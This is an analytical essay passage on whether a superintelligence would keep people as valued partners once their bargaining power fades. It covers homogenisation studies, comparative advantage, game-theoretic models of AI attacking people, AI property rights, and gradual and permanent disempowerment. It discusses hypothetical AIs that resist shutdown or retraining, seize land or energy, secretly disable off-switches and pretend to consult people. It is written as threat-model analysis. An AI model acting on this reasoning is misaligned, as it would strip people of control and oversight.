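Go players have become more like the programs in some respects. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, agreement between human moves and the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor rose steeply after such a program became publicly available in 2017. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the contested areas of the board depend on one another, and finds that professionals now sustain positions closer to the programs' by this measure.

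Two players who both improve will agree more often because they are right more often, even if their errors become no more similar. Suppose a program answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 60 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree 58 per cent of the time. If the person improves to 80 per cent and the errors stay independent, they agree 74 per cent of the time. Beheim also points out that programs that never saw a human game rediscovered many of the openings people prefer. Two minds with different origins can therefore come to resemble each other because both have found good moves.

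*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* divides knowledge into what only people have, what only machines have and what both share. When people learn from an AI, the shared part grows. They become less valuable to the AI only if they also lose knowledge that only they had. The Go studies don't measure this loss, partly because it is hard to find anything that human players know and the best programs don't.

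### From tools to implants and genes

All of this evidence concerns tools, so it is weak evidence about implants or genetic change. A writer can close a chatbot and think for herself, but an implant that guided her attention or supplied her memories might influence how she approached every problem, including whether to turn it off. The story and brainstorming experiments also used short tasks, so they could not show how growing up with an augmentation affects people. For these reasons, the studies may underestimate how alike augmentation could make people.

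Other kinds of augmentation may reduce diversity less than chatbots do. People who use the same chatbot receive similar ideas, whereas people with a genetic change that improved memory would still have different parents, languages and jobs, and so would remember different things. Uploaded minds that ran faster might grow more different from each other, since each would have more time to follow its own interests, but a company could also reduce diversity by copying one successful upload a million times.

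### Whether diversity would survive competition

The experiments at least show that the way people use an AI can affect diversity. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had converged because every idea came from the same prompt. They had a language model play ten characters with different cultures, interests and styles of thinking, and collected 30 plots from each. On a scale where 100 means identical, plots from different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots from the original prompt. Stories that people wrote with these varied plots were as diverse as stories by people who worked alone.

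This shows on a small scale what many different augmentations might achieve. All ten characters came from one model, though, so they could prefer different plots and still make the same factual mistakes. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) also points out that extra assistants may distract people as well as broaden their ideas.

Different kinds of augmentation would survive competition in fields where being unusual is an advantage. A chess player gains from an opening her opponent hasn't prepared for, and an investor gains from seeing what others have overlooked. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 per cent of respondents thought heavy reliance on AI had flattened players' styles, but all of them thought surprise still mattered in games between people. But an engineer whose bridge has to meet a fixed standard gains nothing from an unusual implant, and she will choose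 the popular one if it makes fewer mistakes. Varied augmentations would therefore need support in fields with a single measure of success. A superintelligence could provide it by paying people for how much their advice improved its own estimates, instead of for how accurate they were on their own. Someone who only repeated its answers would then earn nothing, even if those answers were accurate.

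Another proposal is to make augmentation voluntary and keep a large unaugmented population. Some people would refuse for religious or personal reasons, and their errors might remain independent of the AI's. But their advice would be no more useful than it is now, which in the example is a gain of 1 per cent for one person. They would also need augmented people to explain the AI's problems and take their ideas back to it, and these go-betweens might discard any ideas that seemed foolish.

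Augmentation might reduce diversity even if it were optional. The chess reviews on Lichess were optional, and only 29 per cent of players requested one for any of their first 50 games, yet the variety of openings on the whole site apparently fell. People who refused augmentation would still read, hear and learn from those who accepted it. They might also lose their jobs to augmented people, as unaided Go professionals would probably lose tournaments to augmented players. The Amish have kept a distinct way of life in the United States by limiting technology within their own communities, so a group can stay different if it has land, strong institutions and a tolerant government. But if outsiders forbade people to augment themselves in order to keep them different, those people would be a resource, kept for their variety.

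Tools could also be designed to widen disagreement. A tool might ask for its user's opinion before giving its own, offer the best argument against what the user just said, or show different evidence to different members of a group. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results suggest that outside ideas can interrupt copying. But disagreement is useful only if it brings in independent knowledge. A tool that pushed people into random opinions would make their guesses more varied but less accurate.

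Such tools would be slower and more annoying than ones that just gave the answer, so most individuals would probably avoid them. Organisations that suffer badly from shared mistakes have more reason to pay for them. Armies and computer security firms already employ "red teams" to attack their own plans and systems. The tools could therefore remain in use for important decisions even if people stopped using them in ordinary life. But people who used them only at work might have few independent opinions left to contribute there.

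Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, gives a more ambitious reason to reject premise 3. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he argues that the thoughts, feelings and experiences available to humans are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Just as chimpanzees cannot imagine what it is like to be human, people may be unable to imagine what enhanced minds could think and value. If he is right, augmentation could increase diversity by allowing ways of thinking and feeling that neither people nor present AIs have explored. Our augmented descendants might see people today as very similar to one another.

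The argument shows that greater diversity is possible, but not that it is likely. Even if augmentation made more kinds of mind possible, people would not become more diverse if they all adopted similar ones. A superintelligence might also have already built something like the minds that are new to humanity. People would have an advantage if they brought a different history to these new kinds of mind, for instance by starting from human emotions and bodies instead of from text prediction. It is unclear how much of that history would survive a change large enough to create a new kind of mind.

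Bostrom himself has described how competition could defeat this hope. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagines uploaded minds that replace parts of themselves with standard modules because these are more efficient. Minds that kept their own ways of thinking would fall behind, and eventually there might be a flourishing economy in which nobody was conscious or enjoyed anything. He proposes a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level of decision-making, which could restrain such competition.

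A superintelligence free to decide how to treat people could act as such an authority. If it wanted varied human minds, it could pay for unpopular augmentations, protect communities that refused augmentation and keep groups partly separate. But it would also decide which differences to protect, and it might neglect the ones most useful to it because it had not yet noticed their value.

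## Whether a partnership would last once people lost bargaining power

Suppose a superintelligence wants human partners, and augmentation leaves them different enough to be worth consulting. People then have some bargaining power, meaning that they can gain something or impose a loss on the AI by refusing a deal. If the mathematicians stop work, the AI loses their ideas. But it may later find that it can do without those ideas, or take them by force at little risk.

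Under the earlier payoff calculation, the partnership would become exploitation if it became easier to compel people. If people no longer had useful ideas to offer, the partnership would become preservation as long as the AI still cared about them, and neglect or extinction otherwise. The change might be hard to notice, because an AI could keep asking for people's opinions long after it had stopped acting on them.

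### Comparative advantage

One economic argument that people would always have something to offer rests on comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Henry Thompson's claim that an AI would leave mining to people rests on the same principle. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates it with a master weaver who leaves winding yarn to a slower apprentice so that he can stay at the loom.

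Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 units of research or 1,000 units of food in an hour, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or 2 of food. Both want research, and the AI has some use for food, perhaps as fuel. To produce a unit of food, the AI gives up one unit of research, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the AI gives the person 0.75 units of research for each unit of food, both gain.

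| | Without trade | With trade | Gain in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working for an hour | Produces 1 unit of research | Grows 2 units of food and exchanges them for 1.5 of research | 0.5 |
| AI obtaining 2 units of food | Gives up 2 units of research | Pays 1.5 units of research | 0.5 |

The AI gains the equivalent of 1.8 seconds of its own time for every hour the person works. That is very little, but a billion workers would add as much research as 500,000 more AIs. Trade would still benefit both sides if the AI became a million times better at both tasks.

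The economist Noah Smith argued on these grounds, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI surpassed them at everything. His argument works only if something, such as a shortage of chips, limits how much AI there is. Suppose an AI can grow 1,000 units of food in an hour and a person can grow two. If chips are so scarce that an hour of the AI's time is worth $1 million, food grown by the AI costs $1,000 a unit, and the person can earn up to $2,000 an hour. If anyone can run another AI for $10 an hour, the food costs one cent a unit, and the person can earn only two cents an hour. The economist Pascual Restrepo finds something similar in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), where he models an economy with growing computing power. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and the share of income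 that goes to workers falls towards zero.

### What the theorem leaves out

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, adds that an AI could do many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. In the example above, two seconds of explaining and checking for each hour of work would eliminate the AI's gain. The paper also argues that human work might be too poor to use at any price. Few patients would choose a human surgeon over an AI with a higher success rate, even if the human charged much less.

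People also need land and energy. In the simplest version of Ricardo's theorem, labour is the only thing that limits production, so anyone who gets a bad offer can go back to supporting herself. But suppose a farmer eats 10 units of food a day and grows 16 on a rented plot, so she can pay at most 6 in rent. If an AI would pay the equivalent of 100 to cover the plot with solar panels, the owner will rent it to the AI. Growing food is still the farmer's comparative advantage, but she has nowhere to do it. If she owns the plot, she can rent it to the AI herself and live better than before. Her survival then depends on the AI respecting her property rather than on the value of her labour.

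Smith accepts that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. As the reply to him points out, that is a political argument and no longer an economic one. It also depends on governments being able to enforce such limits, which is doubtful if the AI is a superintelligence that owns itself.

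The standard warning is the fate of horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, although horses presumably kept a comparative advantage at something. Maxwell Tabarrok had argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that human work would keep its value. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds that engines could replace horses almost completely, while AI will be a less perfect substitute for people. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new tools to become more productive, and that they will own the AIs and spend the profits on one another's services.

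Ownership doesn't protect people if the AI can choose how to treat them. Tools also stop making their users valuable once the tools work better without them, as chess programs eventually did. A reader of Tabarrok's first essay objected that comparative advantage guaranteed him work but not enough to eat. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* similarly argues that although people still keep some horses for pleasure, no economic law ensures that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that the jobs will pay above any given level.

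The most serious omission is theft. Ricardo compared trading with not trading, but an AI strong enough to rob people has a third option. If the farmer works eight hours a day, trading with her brings the AI 4 units of research a day, while her plot is worth 100 units a day to it. The AI therefore gains far more by taking the plot than by trading, unless taking it would use a lot of resources or the AI objects to doing so.

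### The dispute over colonial history

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's example of the European settlement of America. Ricardo's theorem does not imply that Europeans would have become richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land. Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land.

Those who put more faith in trade reply that Native Americans and Europeans traded a great deal. Native Americans sold furs and deerskins to Europeans for generations, Massachusetts for a time accepted their shell beads as legal currency, and colonists bought large areas of land. Yudkowsky's side answers that many of the land purchases involved deception or pressure, and that the trade was small compared with what settlers took.

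The historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) suggests how both accounts can be right. Around the Great Lakes, Europeans and the Algonquian peoples compromised with one another for well over a century, because neither could get what they wanted by force and each needed the other as an ally and trading partner. After the War of 1812, Americans no longer needed those peoples as allies and wanted their land for farms, so the compromises ended. If White is right, a long period of profitable trade is weak evidence that the stronger side will keep trading once it no longer needs the weaker one.

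A great difference in power does not by itself rule out trade. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that people fail to trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them, not because ants have nothing to offer. People could talk to a superintelligence, so that obstacle would disappear. But communication does not guarantee a lasting partnership, since Native Americans could talk to Europeans and still lost most of their land to them.

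### Giving AI systems property and contracts

If the danger is that one side will attack rather than trade, laws might make trade more attractive. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems the rights that companies already have to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them.

The proposal is mainly for AIs whose goals conflict with people's and whose abilities are roughly human, within a wide margin either way. At present such an AI would be its developer's property. The developer would have strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI would have strong reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The figures are illustrative, and each cell gives the AI's payoff first.

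| Before rights | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because the AI gets more by attacking whatever people do, and people get more by attacking whatever the AI does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

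Promising not to delete the AI would not reliably solve the problem. If people kept the AI working on their own projects but treated it somewhat better than the law now requires, it would need a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and people would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met if dominating the AI is worth 5,000 to people, but not if it is worth 3,999. The AI might also expect them to break the promise later. A contract not to attack would be no better, because a successful attack might leave no court in which to sue.

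Courts can enforce smaller deals, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, such a deal gives each side 3 units and leaves them free to make another, while an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained by attacking.

| After rights | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
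| AI trades | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still does best by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show by giving something up that people intend to cooperate. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it for breaking laws against fraud or building up its own power. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves without oversight, or give them full privacy.

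Evidence from India and Israel suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But in neither case could one side replace everything the other produced, as a superintelligence might.

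The model overstates how safe trade is. In it, an AI that attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it had earned before. A real AI could probably keep its earlier earnings, so it would compare the 5,000 with what it expects to gain from future trade. If there is a chance p after each deal that people will have nothing more to offer, the AI can expect 1/p deals worth 3 each, or 3/p in total. That exceeds 5,000 only if p is below 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that the AI values later gains less than immediate ones, and suggest that including it would generally only raise the number of deals needed to make trade better than attack. But if the AI is impatient enough, it will prefer to attack however many deals are on offer.

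Fighting also destroys resources. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. An AI with a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 per cent could expect about 98 per cent, so it would prefer peace only if people accepted less than 2 per cent.

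Salib and Goldstein accept that rights make no difference to an AI that had nothing to gain from people and could defeat them with almost no losses. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling repair robots would use computing time. If it is short of energy, it does best to seize the power supply and let people starve. They hope that a more capable AI would end the shortage by inventing fusion reactors. But there are infinitely many primes, so an AI that wanted as many as possible could use any amount of energy and would eventually run short again.

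### Who would enforce the rights

At first, human courts would protect the AI's rights against people. If the AI became much stronger, people would need protection from it, and courts could protect them only if someone could make the AI obey. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers forced the Cherokee west on a journey that killed thousands.

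Salib and Goldstein suggest ways for people to keep some power to enforce a partnership. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than them. These measures could work against an AI that depended on factories people controlled, but they would stop working once it had secretly disabled the system or built factories elsewhere. Giving the AI rights might even help it do either, since it could spend its earnings on becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger and would severely penalise AIs that tried.

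### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without any attack or broken contract. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

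If taxes on people's work supply 60 per cent of a government's revenue, a general strike is a serious threat. If AI companies later supply 97 per cent, the same strike costs the government at most 3 per cent of its revenue. People still have the right to strike, but it no longer gives them much bargaining power.

Losses of bargaining power can reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that suit them, and a government that depends on their taxes has less reason to refuse. AI might also produce most of the news and entertainment that shape what voters think. Each step could be profitable or popular, and no single AI would need to be hostile or far more capable than the one before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford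 what they need to survive.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, but it was already a well-established democracy when it found its first large oil field in 1969. Its police, soldiers and civil servants are also people, who could refuse an order to cancel elections. A government that used AI for these jobs would remove that protection as well.

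*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But the losses might interrupt that progress. Mass unemployment could lead people to vote for strict limits on AI while their votes still counted, or cause unrest that stopped companies from building data centres.

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user intended. People could then ask their AIs to warn them when they were losing influence and to help them keep it. He worries more that a few people would use AI to seize power. But good advice may not be enough when people who follow it lose out to competitors. A loyal AI might correctly tell a factory owner that automation was weakening workers everywhere, and also that her factory would close if she did not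 automate. Greenblatt's argument also depends on AIs that serve their users, so it is less reassuring about a superintelligence with goals of its own.

People can also keep rights without being economically useful. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who cannot strike. But pensioners can vote, they once worked, and most workers expect to grow old, whereas a superintelligence would not expect to become human.

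If gradual disempowerment happened before anyone built a superintelligence, people would have little bargaining power left by the time the superintelligence decided how to treat them.

### Comfortable and permanent disempowerment

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that if AI development continues on its present course, a likely outcome is that people survive and live well but never regain control. Like Christiano, he relies on AIs caring slightly about humanity. He compares this to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most would not want it to die out or suffer if they could prevent this safely and with only a trivial sacrifice.

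Nesov thinks an advanced superintelligence would be limited only by matter and energy, because it would already have the best possible technology. Once it had set aside some resources for people, it could give them as good a life as those resources allowed. Being useless puts people at risk in most arguments about trade, but here it would protect them, because a superintelligence with no use for human labour would have no reason to mistreat people as farmers mistreat hens.

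People would lose their share of the universe. Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If humanity received just one, with 100 billion stars, there would be about twelve stars for each person now alive. But the AIs would have almost everything else, and no human could ever grow to match them. Nesov thinks people could keep far more by delaying superintelligence, even for 1,000 years, until they knew how to build it safely.

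In the terms used here, this is preservation. Readers of the essay objected that it requires AIs to value people within a narrow range, since AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out and AIs that valued them slightly more might share power. They also raised the earlier worry that an AI might make Earth uninhabitable before it had enough resources to spare people with only a small share of them. Nesov replied that even an AI willing to devote very little to humanity could recreate it later from an archive. He acknowledged that everyone now alive would be killed in that case, so the "future of humanity" he expects to survive need not include any present person.

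He also suggests that people might keep some bargaining power for longer than most forecasters expect. The first AIs to match human abilities might fear that a superintelligence would not share their goals either, and might prevent anyone from building one until they had solved that problem. One reader thought this unlikely, because an AI might not be attached to its present values and might welcome a more capable successor.

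### What could make a partnership last

As long as people are useful to the AI, it has a reason of its own to keep consulting them. But their usefulness protects them from exploitation only in work they would do badly if coerced. The AI loses its reason to consult them if it finds a better source of advice, and it may find one at any time while it is still improving.

Several competing AIs could give people influence out of proportion to their strength. If two rival AIs each controlled 49 per cent of the world's resources and people controlled 2 per cent, each AI would want people on its side. If one AI controlled 60 per cent, people's support could no longer tip the balance. Rivals can also make deals at a weaker party's expense. In the nineteenth century Siam kept its independence between the British and French empires, though it lost territory to both. Poland's three powerful neighbours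 had divided all of it among themselves by 1795.

Institutions that AIs need for their own dealings might protect people too. An AI might defend everyone's property because it worries that if others can rob people, a stronger AI could rob it next. But AIs could agree to respect one another's property and not people's. American courts enforced contracts between settlers while settlers were taking Native American land. Institutions become less reliable protection as people become less able to penalize an AI that breaks the rules.

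If an AI cared about people for their own sake, its care would not depend on what they could do for it or to it, so it could outlast the loss of all their bargaining power. But caring only about their welfare would not stop the AI from making every decision for them. For the partnership to last, the AI would have to value their having a say, even when it thought their choices were worse than its own. It would also have to preserve that attitude whenever it redesigned itself or built a successor. Nesov expects sufficiently competent AIs to manage this. If an AI failed to, people might not notice its concern for their choices fading, and could do nothing about it if they did.
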